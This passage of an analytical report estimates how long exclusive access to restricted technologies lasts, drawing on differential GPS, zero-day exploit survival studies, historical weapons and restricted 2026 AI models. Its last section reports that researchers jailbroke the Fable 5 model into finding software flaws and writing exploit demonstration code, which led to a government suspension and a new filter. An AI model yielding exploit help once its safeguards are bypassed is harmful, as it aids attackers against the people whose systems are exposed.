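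Suppose surveyors have determined the position of a station on the coast. The station's computer uses that position and a satellite's reported orbit to calculate that the satellite is 21,000,000 metres away. The station's receiver measures 21,000,042 metres. A satellite clock error of 140 billionths of a second could cause that 42-metre error. The station does the same for every other satellite in view and broadcasts the errors by radio.

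A boat 50 km away measures its distance to the first satellite as 21,020,047 metres and subtracts 42 metres to get 21,020,005. If the true distance is 21,020,003 metres, the correction has reduced the error from 44 metres to 2. The boat corrects its distances to the other satellites in the same way and calculates its position from the corrected figures.

This works because a wrong satellite clock adds the same error to everyone's measurements. False orbit data affect people in different places slightly differently, so the correction becomes less accurate with distance from the station. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Differential Global Positioning System (DGPS)* (1999) gives the loss of accuracy as up to a metre for every 150 km.

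The errors also changed constantly, so a correction went out of date. Officials agreed limits on how fast they could change, which the National Academies list as 2 metres per second, with the rate itself changing by at most 19 millimetres per second every second. A correction ten seconds old could therefore be wrong by 20 metres. But stations also broadcast the rate of change, so a receiver could project the correction forward. After ten seconds, the projection would be wrong by at most

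$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.019 \times 10^2 = 0.95$ metres

A differential GPS station corrects both natural errors, such as atmospheric delays, and the errors deliberately added to the civilian signal. The U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center puts the typical error of its differential service at 1 to 3 metres. The military's standard for keyed receivers was 21 metres, so a civilian with differential GPS could get a more precise position than a soldier with an ordinary military receiver.

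### Nominal and effective duration

A restriction's nominal duration is how long it stays in force, and its effective duration is how long it keeps people from getting the restricted capability. The American limit on sharp satellite images of Israel, for example, stayed in force for about eight years after it stopped working. Selective Availability (SA), the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS, lost much of its effect sooner after it began than the imagery limit did.

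The US Coast Guard needed accuracy of 8 to 20 metres to guide ships into harbour, and SA, the error the military deliberately added to civilian signals, made plain GPS too inaccurate for that. The Coast Guard had begun researching differential methods, which correct GPS errors, in 1987, and it tested them from a radio beacon at Montauk Point, New York, in 1989. An industry committee published a standard format for the corrections by January 1990, about two months before the military turned SA on. *USCG DGPS Navigation Service*, a 1995 Marine Link article by the Coast Guard officer Gene Hall, dates the first continuous public broadcast of the Coast Guard's corrections to 15 August 1990.

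| Event | Date | Time since SA began |
|---|---|---|
| First continuous public corrections, from Montauk Point | August 1990 | under 5 months |
| Commercial services cover most populated areas of the world | by 1995 | about 5 years at most |
| Coast Guard service begins initial operation | January 1996 | 5 years 10 months |
| Coast Guard network is complete | March 1999 | almost 9 years |
| SA ends | May 2000 | 10 years 1 month |

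The second row comes from the National Research Council, which found in 1995 that commercial and government services routinely gave accuracies close to one metre. It does not say when each area got its service, so five years is an upper limit, and SA was off for nine or ten months of that time. For someone in a populated area who was willing to pay, the restriction therefore worked for at most a little over four years, less than half the nominal ten.

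Surveyors lost even less, because they could record signals at a known point and an unknown one and compare the two later, without a live broadcast. Drivers and hikers mostly had plain GPS receivers that couldn't get corrections, so for them the restriction lasted until 2000, and car navigation could be wrong by a block or two. The broadcast corrections were also less dependable than official coverage dates suggest. More than a year after the Coast Guard began initial operation, Ocean Navigator reported that the service was still often unavailable.

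### Did it still stop an enemy?

Selective Availability (SA) was meant to deny accuracy to hostile forces, so its effect on them matters more than its effect on civilians. Defence officials argued that an enemy was more likely to use the uncorrected civil signal than to set up differential GPS. They also thought American forces could jam or destroy any local differential stations.

The National Research Council disagreed. A station was small and cheap, and soldiers could install one in under an hour. It could broadcast at low power in very short bursts, which would make it hard to find. The council expected that any enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could also set up a station. Pace and colleagues estimated that such weapons could appear within 12 to 18 months in areas that already had differential networks.

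A weapon in flight would have had more trouble than a ship in receiving signals from a ground station. Pace and colleagues calculated that a cruise missile at a height of 100 metres could receive a line-of-sight signal only within about 40 km of the station. Lower radio frequencies reach farther but need more power. SA may therefore have remained somewhat useful against long-range cruise missiles after it was useless against surveyors and ships. It made little difference to ballistic missiles such as the Scud, whose largest errors had other causes.

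Neither study mentions an enemy using differential GPS to guide a weapon in these years. Civilians were using differential GPS services to get around SA, but the argument that SA no longer worked against hostile forces is based on what those forces could have done.

### Why the government gave it up

Differential services, which worked around Selective Availability (SA), did not by themselves make the government end the restriction. They were already widespread in 1995, when the National Research Council recommended setting SA to zero immediately, but SA stayed on for five more years.

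Pace and colleagues found no compelling economic or security reason either to keep SA on in peacetime or to turn it off. They advised waiting until the armed forces had shown that they could deny GPS to an enemy in a war zone by other means. A Senate bill of July 1995 similarly provided for SA to end within a year unless the Defense Department produced a plan for such methods. Clinton's 1996 directive set a 2006 deadline for ending SA, with yearly reviews from 2000, to give the military time to prepare.

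The main alternative was jamming. GPS signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a small transmitter can drown them out in one region while receivers elsewhere keep full accuracy. Jamming also defeats differential GPS, because corrections are useless to a receiver that can't pick up the satellite signals.

In *The Significance of SA Off*, Bond (2000) argued that the government ended SA because secret tests had shown that jamming worked. He was speaking to supporters of Loran, an older navigation system that uses ground transmitters, and wanted to show that GPS needed a backup. The official explanation of May 2000 partly supports him, since it gives regional denial as the basis for the decision and the growth of differential GPS as another factor. But it describes only a commitment to develop and use regional denial methods, while Bond claimed they had already proved reliable.

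Civilian demand gave the government a reason to end SA. By 2000 people were using more than 4 million GPS receivers, and officials expected the market to grow from $8 billion to $16 billion in three years, according to *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*. Phone companies would soon have to locate emergency callers, and a more accurate basic GPS signal offered a cheap way to do it. But Pace and colleagues had doubted that ending SA would do much for the market, because falling prices mattered more to most buyers and those who needed precision could already get it.

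Foreign systems probably added some pressure. Russia's GLONASS satellites did not degrade their civil signal, and Europe was planning its own system, Galileo. Lopez quoted a 1995 report warning that SA made foreign governments reluctant to depend on GPS. But Pace and colleagues thought GLONASS was unlikely to become a true alternative while the United States supported GPS properly, and Galileo was still years from launch. Aviation Today collected theories that Clinton had timed the announcement to undermine Galileo, to influence a conference on radio frequencies or to help Al Gore's election campaign. It offered no firm evidence for these theories and noted that the military's review might just have shown that SA was no longer needed.

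The sequence of events suggests that the government ended Selective Availability (SA) when it did for military reasons. Differential GPS had made SA less useful by 1995, but the government kept it until the armed forces had, or expected soon to have, something better. Without a substitute, SA might well have continued for several more years, with little effect on users who could correct for it.

The government could still have restored SA on the satellites in orbit after 2000, but left it at zero even after the attacks of September 2001. Government Executive's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals* (2007) reports that James Schlesinger, a former Defense Secretary who chaired an official advisory board on GPS, said in 2007 that he could not conceive of a scenario in which SA had any credibility. On 18 September that year, President Bush accepted a Defense Department recommendation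 to stop buying satellites with SA, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007).

### What remains military

The military still restricts access to its precise signal. Since 31 January 1994, the satellites have broadcast it encrypted as the Y-code, which only receivers with the right keys can use. Newer satellites also send a second encrypted military signal, the M-code. American forces share keys with some allies.

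The encrypted signals no longer give the military much of an advantage in accuracy. *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) says that civilian receivers should in theory match military ones under normal conditions. The encrypted signals are more useful against interference, because an enemy without the keys can't easily imitate them to send a receiver to the wrong place, and the Y-code is harder to jam than the original civil signal. The satellites also send the Y-code on a second frequency, so the National Academies recommended that American forces learn to navigate on that frequency alone while jamming the civil signal on the first. Exclusive use of the encrypted signals has lasted more than 32 years and continues.

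## How long do secret software flaws stay exclusive?

The holder of a secret software flaw has much less control than the operator of GPS, because the flaw is in every copy of the program and anyone who looks in the right place can find it. In the best-documented private collection, nearly two thirds of the flaws stayed secret for three years and about half for five years.

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so the maker has had zero days to fix it. An exploit is code that uses a flaw, for example to run an attacker's commands on someone else's computer. Installing every update doesn't protect a computer from zero-days, because updates only fix flaws the maker knows about. Among past technologies, zero-days are the closest to the AI cyber models of 2026, which are valuable largely because they find such flaws.

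Intelligence agencies keep some zero-days secret so that they can break into well-maintained computers. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, used four in Microsoft software. But an agency that keeps a flaw secret leaves everyone else who uses the software exposed, including people in its own country. In the United States, officials from several agencies decide whether to keep a flaw secret or report it to the software's maker through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. One of their main considerations is how likely someone else is to find the same flaw.

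### The lives of 207 exploits

Hardly anyone outside government had data on how long software flaws stay secret until the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) analysed the records of a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits for them. The study calls the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its collection is a reasonable stand-in for an intelligence agency's. The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, but omit another 20 to 30 from the later years that were too sensitive to share.

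By March 2016 outsiders had exposed the flaws behind 75 of the exploits. Another 66 used flaws that were still secret in current software. To account for the flaws that were still secret, Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, a method common in medical research that counts the time each case has lasted so far. They applied it to 127 exploits with known start dates, measuring the time from when BUSBY found the flaw until an outsider made it public.

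Half of the flaws became public within 5.07 years. A quarter did so within about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart estimated the average life at 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. They had to extrapolate to get this average, because many flaws were still secret when the data ended. They assumed that the rate of loss stays the same at every age and estimated it at 0.145 a year, which gives

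$\text{average life} = 1 / 0.145 \approx 6.9 \text{ years}$

A constant rate of exposure fits the data reasonably well, but flaws seem more likely to be exposed in their first year than in later ones. Outsiders exposed 26 of the 127 flaws, about 21%, in the first year, and about 10 or 11% of the remaining flaws in each of the next two years. Outsiders may have found the easy flaws first. If so, a flaw that has stayed secret for a year is more likely than a new one to stay secret for another year. We would expect the opposite pattern for a weapon that rivals get closer to building every year.

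Ablon and Bogart also looked for traits that predict a long life and found none that was statistically significant. Flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, had an estimated average life of 6.5 years, compared with 6.9 years for closed software. With only 63 losses in the sample, the study could easily have missed real differences.

These figures probably overstate how long BUSBY had each flaw to itself. They record only when a flaw became public, not when a foreign agency found the same flaw and kept it secret, which is what critics of secrecy worry about most, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. The survival analysis also left out nine flaws that BUSBY had bought from outsiders, because their start dates were missing. Seven of the nine became public, after an average of about 17 months. Nine is a very small sample, but someone outside BUSBY knew about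 each of these flaws from the start.

Exclusive use can also end without anyone else finding the flaw. Programmers sometimes remove a flaw without noticing it when they rewrite part of a program, as they did with 21 of the 207. Several researchers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working this way. A customer therefore can't count on using an exploit for 6.9 years, even if nobody else learns of the flaw.

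### Two rediscovery rates

The study's other well-known figure is that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a rate more than twice as high. They studied 2,679 reports of flaws, nearly all serious, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that secures internet connections. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second party independently reported it, usually before a fix was public.

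Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were found more than once. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that figure is based on two duplicates among 57 flaws, and OpenSSL's records were incomplete. For example, they list only one finder for Heartbleed, which two groups found within days of each other in 2014 after it had gone unnoticed for years.

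Herr and colleagues published an earlier version of the paper in July 2017 with higher rediscovery rates, reaching 19.6% for the whole dataset in 2016. They later removed some of the Chrome duplicates after finding that Google's automatic testing system, or a single person, had reported the same flaw twice. They also dropped a calculation suggesting that rediscovery of the NSA's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Too little is known about the NSA's flaws to support that estimate.

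The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. The Harvard study covered flaws that people had reported to the software's maker, often for a reward, and many of these searchers used similar tools. BUSBY had chosen flaws that it could turn into working exploits, and some were probably harder to find. The type of flaw can affect how often it is rediscovered. In figures that Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, gave Herr and colleagues, the most severe flaws had a rediscovery rate of 16.9%, compared with 28.1% for the next level down.

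The two studies also counted different events. The Harvard study counted any second discovery of a flaw, including one by the software's own maker, while Ablon and Bogart counted only flaws that became public.

Much of the remaining gap comes from how Ablon and Bogart calculated their 5.7%. For each year, they worked out what share of the whole stockpile outsiders had exposed, and then took the median of those shares. The stockpile included flaws whose status nobody knew and flaws that programmers had already removed from current software, which made the share smaller. The median also gives little weight to the worst years. Their survival analysis, which avoids both problems, implies a much higher yearly chance of loss:

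$1 - e^{-0.145} \approx 13.5\%$

That is close to the Harvard study's 12.7%, though partly by coincidence, since the flaws and the events were different. For a single flaw, I would use 13.5% rather than 5.7%. Over three years the choice makes a large difference:

| Source of the rate | Chance of loss in a year | Chance of lasting three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, share of stockpile | 5.76% | 84% |
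| Ablon and Bogart, survival analysis | 13.5% | 65% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 71% |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% | 67% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 48% |

Ablon and Bogart also measured three-year survival directly, without assuming a constant rate, and got 63%.

The three-year figures from the Harvard study are less reliable, because most rediscoveries came soon after the first report. For Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second finder within a month and 10.2% within a year. The flaws left after the first few weeks may be harder to find, in which case more than 67% would stay exclusive for three years. But people also stop reporting a flaw once a fix is out, and if that explains the slowdown, the true figure is lower.

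People have used both rates to argue about whether governments should keep zero-days. Ablon and Bogart thought a low rate could support keeping them, because it could mean either that flaws are so plentiful that fixing one protects users very little, or that they are so hard to find that nobody else is likely to discover the same one. Herr told CyberScoop that if the rate was as high as his study found, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each decision more closely. The rate alone can't settle whether to keep a flaw, because a flaw in software that hospitals and power stations use may be too dangerous to keep even if the chance of rediscovery is small.

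### EternalBlue and the loss of a stockpile

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years, about as long as the median flaw in BUSBY's collection lasted. It then lost the exploit to a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which began publishing NSA tools in August 2016.

Microsoft released a fix for the flaw on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. Four weeks later, on 12 May, criminals or a hostile state released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers and locked their files. It hit hundreds of thousands of machines worldwide, including many in British hospitals. In late June, an attack called NotPetya also used EternalBlue and badly disrupted several multinational companies.

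The fix had been available for two months before WannaCry, but many organisations had not installed it. The NSA's exclusive use had ended even before the fix, when someone took the exploit. The date this happened isn't publicly known.

A stolen exploit is useful much sooner than captured hardware. Germany took over a year to turn a captured British radar set into equipment of its own, while anyone who downloaded EternalBlue had a working copy at once. Even someone who learns only of a flaw doesn't need long to build an exploit for it. BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days.

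Theft can end exclusive use of a whole collection at once, whereas independent finders expose flaws one at a time. If independent finders exposed 13.5% of an agency's 100 secret flaws each year, the agency would expect to lose 13 or 14 in a year and almost never all of them, but one thief could take all 100. The Shadow Brokers' release included several serious flaws, and Herr and colleagues note that outsiders had already found and fixed only one of five.

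The rediscovery rates leave out the important risk that flaws will be stolen or leaked. None of the researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that a leak had exposed any of their flaws. If an agency also had a 10% chance each year of having its whole collection stolen, a flaw's chance of staying exclusive for one year would fall from 86.5% to about 78%, and for three years from 65% to 47%. The 10% is only an illustration, because too few thefts are known to give a reliable rate.

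### Has AI made rediscovery faster?

In October 2026 researchers and software makers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month Black October. The flaws included PHP2Shell and several in GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an exponential rise in known flaws and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. Lambert treats the wave as a sign that the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise, though he says he is not a security expert.

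A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had become freely downloadable in April. After October he largely stood by this, but less confidently. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI used a downloadable model to build a Firefox exploit, but a real attacker would still have had to lure victims to a malicious website.

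The October wave of disclosures doesn't show whether the rediscovery rate has risen. A disclosure counts as a rediscovery only if someone else already knew of the flaw, so the number of disclosures could rise sharply even if AI systems and human researchers kept finding different flaws. They are more likely to find different ones if software contains very many flaws. Anyone who secretly held a flaw disclosed in October lost exclusive knowledge of it, but nobody outside the agencies and exploit companies knows how many of those flaws were in their collections.

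There are still good reasons to expect AI to raise the rate at which outsiders find any given flaw. It lets more people, including the defenders in Project Glasswing, search more code. Many of them will also use the same few models, which may lead them to the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart noted in 2017 that several researchers could find even a deeply buried flaw if they used the same techniques. If AI tripled the rate, from 0.145 to 0.435 a year, a flaw's chance of staying secret for three years would drop from 65% to 27%.

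One test would be to repeat the Harvard study's count on reports from 2026 and compare the rate with the 14% it found for Firefox in 2012–16. The comparison would have to allow for faster repairs. If AI also helps software makers fix flaws within days, a second finder has less time to report the same flaw, so the recorded rate could fall even if secret flaws were being found faster.

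## What typical duration do the past cases give?

In the six main cases, the median time was 3.7 years before another state could do the same thing and about 5.5 years before the public could. The first figure changes little when any one case is dropped, but the second depends heavily on a few choices about what to count.

### The six cases together

Each row covers one technology. We count from its first working use or the nearest date on record, except for GPS, where we count from the start of the restriction. A foreign army can buy whatever the public can buy, so the time until a technology became publicly available is also an upper limit on the time until a second holder had it. For GPS and software flaws, we have only that upper limit.

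| Case | Start | End event | Years to second holder | Years to public availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne centimetre radar | March 1941 | Germany flies a set rebuilt mainly from British parts (June 1943); Radiation Laboratory books appear (1947) | 2.3 | about 6 |
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | Soviet test (August 1949); none yet for the public | 4.1 | over 81 (unfinished) |
| Photographs from orbit | August 1960 | Soviet Zenit satellite (April 1962); public images with 10-metre detail (1986) | 1.7 | about 25 |
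| Public-key cipher | November 1973 | RSA (April 1977) | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Precise GPS | March 1990 | Commercial corrections in most populated areas (by 1995) | at most 5 | at most 5 |
| Secret software flaw | when BUSBY found it | Public disclosure | at most 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Median | | | 3.7 | about 5.5 |

The median time before a second holder had the technology is 3.7 years, halfway between the middle two of the six cases, the cipher (3.3 years) and the bomb (4.1 years). The median time before the public had it is about 5.5 years, halfway between software flaws (5.1 years) and radar (about 6 years). The software figure is itself a median for many flaws.

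The mean of the public column is about 21 years, but it is a poor summary because the atomic bomb accounts for most of it. Private buyers still can't get a bomb, and each year that remains true adds two months to the mean.

### How far the medians move

Earlier sections gave several defensible end events for most of these cases. Replacing one with another has very different effects on the two medians:

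| Change | Median years to second holder | Median years to public availability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Radar ends when German night fighters use a set in combat | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Imagery counts one-metre detail | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| GPS ends with the first public corrections in August 1990 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| GPS ends when the government stops adding the error in May 2000 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| Differential cryptanalysis (about 15 years) replaces the public-key cipher | 4.6 | 10.5 |
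| Both of the last two changes | 4.6 | 12.5 |
| Any one case dropped | 3.3 to 4.1 | 5.1 to 6 |

The public median is fragile because no case lies between 6 and 25 years. Three cases fall between 3 and 5 years, and radar is just above them. If one or two of the short cases had longer durations than radar, the median would fall in the gap between 6 and 25 years.

What counts as a single case matters even more. Counting the five levels of satellite image sharpness as five separate cases would give a public median of 18.5 years from the same history.

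The second-holder median may be too high, because the GPS and software figures are upper limits. If both true figures were shorter than 1.7 years, the median would be 2.0 years instead of 3.7.

### Counting advantages that haven't ended

Exclusive government control of the bomb has not ended, but it has already lasted far longer than the median, so the median stays the same whether private access comes next year or never. Unfinished cases are harder to handle when the record stops in the middle of the range, as it does for the proximity fuze. Germany still had no equivalent when it surrendered, 28 months after the fuze's first success.

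Survival analysis uses those 28 months and assumes nothing about later ones. Each time a holder loses an advantage, the method works out what fraction of the advantages still running have survived. It then multiplies these fractions together. If $n_i$ advantages are still running just before time $t_i$ and holders lose $d_i$ of them at that time, the chance of an advantage lasting beyond time t is

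$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$

Here is the calculation for the fuze and the four main cases with a firm date for the second holder:

| Months | What happens | Still running just before | Fraction that survives | Chance of lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Soviet Union photographs from orbit | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 27 | Germany flies a rebuilt radar | 4 | 3/4 | 60% |
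| 28 | Germany surrenders without the fuze | 3 | no loss | 60% |
| 40 | MIT researchers find RSA | 2 | 1/2 | 30% |
| 49 | Soviet Union tests a bomb | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The calculation counts the fuze as a surviving advantage at 20 and 27 months, then drops it without treating it as a loss. This gives a 60% chance that an advantage lasts three years. Leaving the fuze out altogether gives 50%, because two of the four remaining cases lasted that long. Treating the German surrender as the end of the fuze's advantage gives 40%.

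The drop from 60% to 50% is typical of leaving out unfinished cases, because longer-lasting advantages are more likely to be ongoing when someone compiles the list.

Hariri and Wingender (2025) faced the same problem in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* with countries that had never acquired a given weapon. They counted each one as a 50-year delay in a map of average delays, but left them out of a statistical model. The 50-year figure is arbitrary, but it keeps the slowest countries in the average.

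Survival analysis assumes that the reason for losing track of a case is unrelated to how close it was to ending. That is reasonable for the fuze, since Germany surrendered for reasons unrelated to its fuze research. It is less safe for software flaws, because the exploits that BUSBY withheld from the study may have been the ones it expected to keep longest.

### Three cases from outside the list

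A fairer test of the 3.7-year median is to apply it to technologies that were not used to calculate it. The dates below are the ones historians and defence analysts usually give.

| Technology | First holder | Second holder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth aircraft in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | about 34 years |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads, first flight tests | United States, 1968 | Soviet Union, 1973 | about 5 years |
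| Armed drones | United States, 2001 | Israel, about 2004 | about 3 years |

Two of the three gaps are close to the median. For missiles carrying several warheads that can be aimed at separate targets, the gap is again about five years, counting from when each side put them into service. For drones, we count from 2001, when the United States first fired missiles from a Predator. Hariri and Wingender date the armed drone from 1995, when the Predator was introduced as an unarmed spy plane, which would make the gap nine years. The Israeli date is also uncertain, because Israel did not officially acknowledge its armed drones until 2022 and may have had them earlier than outsiders think.

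The drone case also shows that wide availability can come long after a second country gets the technology. E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* says American limits on sales at first confined drone warfare to two countries. According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, African countries received about two deliveries of one or more military drones a year from 1995 to 2019, then nearly 13 a year from 2020 to September 2023. CNAS attributes the worldwide increase in armed drones largely to China and Turkey entering the market.

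Stealth is far from the median. A stealth aircraft's shape and surface reflect very little of a radar's energy back to it. CSET's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* describes how a single stealth aircraft could destroy several targets in the 1991 Gulf War, when attacking one defended target had previously required dozens of aircraft. The American F-117 was the first to enter service, in 1983. No other country put a stealth aircraft of its own into service until China's J-20, 34 years later, although the United States had by then begun delivering stealthy F-35s to its allies.

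The gap is shorter if we count only fifth-generation fighters, which Hariri and Wingender define as combining stealth with better sensors and sustained supersonic flight. The first was the American F-22 in 2005, and China's J-20 followed 12 years later. That is a fair figure for how long China took to match the best American fighter, but it waited the full 34 years for any stealth aircraft of its own.

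If every advantage had the same constant yearly chance of ending, a median of 3.7 years would imply a chance of about 17% a year. Roughly 1 advantage in 9 would then last 12 years, and 1 in 600 would last 34. A single yearly rate therefore can't describe all of these technologies, and some belong to a group with a much lower rate. Adding all three test cases to the original six raises the median only to 4.1 years, because the median doesn't depend on how long the longest case lasted.

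### Larger samples

Companies also want new technologies to themselves. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long 46 major new products were on sale before competitors began to enter the market. The average fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

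The later figure is very close to the 3.7-year median, but the agreement may be partly luck. A competitor can buy a new product and take it apart, which Soviet engineers couldn't do with an American bomb. But Stalin ordered his country's physicists to work on nothing else, which no company could do.

The downward trend may matter more than the agreement, because it raises the possibility that a median drawn from cases since 1941 is too long for the present. Between about 1900 and the mid-1970s, the average gap halved roughly every 23 years. If it had kept falling at that pace, it would be about nine months in 2026, but that projects 40 years past the end of the data, so it's weak evidence of how fast competitors move today. The six main cases show no such decline. The first three took 2.3, 4.1 and 1.7 years to reach a second holder. Of the later three, one took 3.3 years and the other two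 took at most about 5.

In a 1985 study of 100 American companies, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals usually knew about a company's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year. A rival may still need a factory, suppliers and trained staff to use those details, so Mansfield's figures are a better guide to how long secrets last than to how long exclusive use lasts.

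Even published knowledge takes time to spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to trace how research moved through the American economy. The most common delay before one company's work was used by another was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Secrecy explains little of the delay for science, because the papers were open to anyone. Ending all secrecy around a technology would therefore not by itself reduce the time to second holder to zero.

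Hariri and Wingender have the largest sample of weapons, covering 29 kinds, from muskets to armed drones, in nearly all countries between 1816 and 2023. They measure each country's adoption lag, the time from a weapon's first use by any state to its use by that country. The lag averages between five and ten years for the most advanced countries (Western Europe, Russia and the United States).

That average is longer than the 3.7-year median because it includes every advanced country that eventually got the weapon, while the median covers only the time to the second holder. The study's descriptions of individual weapons show how short that time could be. Britain used the first tanks in 1916 and France followed in 1917. Germany and Britain both introduced jet fighters in 1944. All of these were wartime weapons, and the study found that countries at war within ten years of a weapon's invention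 adopted it about two and a half years sooner than they otherwise would have.

Adoption lags also include years when countries could have had a technology but didn't want it. Prussia issued its breech-loading rifle in 1848, but only a few of its allies copied it before Prussian victories in 1864 and 1866 showed how much faster it fired. By 1870 nearly every state had a breech-loader. Other armies had underrated the rifle, which wasn't secret during those years.

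Civilians can be even slower to adopt a technology. The Royal Navy began covering its ships' hulls with copper in 1779 and had finished by 1786. Only 3% of the merchant ships on Lloyd's register had copper that year, and 18% had it thirty years later. *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, also by Hariri and Wingender, similarly finds that since at least 1850, countries outside the West have generally taken up new weapons much faster than other new technology. Data on how slowly civilian inventions spread would therefore exaggerate how long a military lead over those countries lasts.

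### What a handful of cases can support

Suppose, generously, that the six main cases were a random sample of all such advantages. Each would have an even chance of being longer or shorter than the true median, so the chance that all six fell on the same side of it is

$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 3\%$

We could then be about 97% confident that the true median lies between the shortest and longest cases. That range is usefully narrow for the time to second holder, at 1.7 to 5.1 years, but the range for public availability runs from 3.3 to more than 81 years, which is almost no help. The figure of 5.5 years describes these six technologies and shouldn't be used to forecast another.

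The six cases are not a random sample. All are famous, and most are American or British. Studies of this question also tend to use the same few technologies. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a thesis for the US Air Force, compares early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth. Brow writes that he included stealth mainly because the advantage had lasted so long. Stealth is therefore useful for learning how an advantage can last, but including it would distort any estimate of how often advantages last.

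Brow also notes that an advantage lasts longer over a weak opponent than over one with similar technical resources. The second-holder figures mostly describe the Soviet Union and wartime Germany, which had strong scientists and urgent reasons to catch up. India, by contrast, first tested a nuclear bomb almost 29 years after the United States did. A defence ministry would be wrong to expect a smaller rival to catch up in 3.7 years.

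For a strong and determined rival, the six cases, two of the three test cases and the later companies in Agarwal and Gort's sample all support an estimate of a few years, although their technologies and methods of measurement differ. The evidence is not precise enough to justify the decimal place, so "two to five years" is a more honest estimate.

A sample this small is least informative about unusually long advantages. In all six main cases, a second holder had the technology within little more than five years. But even if 39% of all advantages lasted longer than that, a random sample of six would include none of them about one time in twenty.

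## Who has had first access to restricted AI models, and for how long?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear of misuse, then released the model in stages over about nine months. In 2026 developers have instead offered their strongest models in two versions, a public one that blocks dangerous requests and one for vetted users that blocks fewer. The public waited 63 days for the first public version of Anthropic's Mythos models. After more than seven months, the public still doesn't have the functions that Anthropic considers most dangerous.

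### Mythos and Fable

When Project Glasswing began on 7 April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The partners agreed to use it to defend their own and open-source programs, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic had no plans to release the model to the public, and its terms already excluded companies based in China or Russia.

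On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Seven days later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so the work may have been nearly finished when the company made the earlier statement.

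Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview for Glasswing partners on the day Fable 5 launched. Fable 5 passes most questions about cybersecurity, chemistry and biology to Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

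Many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Glasswing was announced, so counting from the announcement understates the public's wait. If those partners began sometime in March, vetted users had a Mythos-class model for 70 to 100 days before the public did.

### The export-control directive

Three days after Fable's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

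The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, attackers could already get the same help from other models. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but the government didn't publish a competing assessment with its order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

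Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

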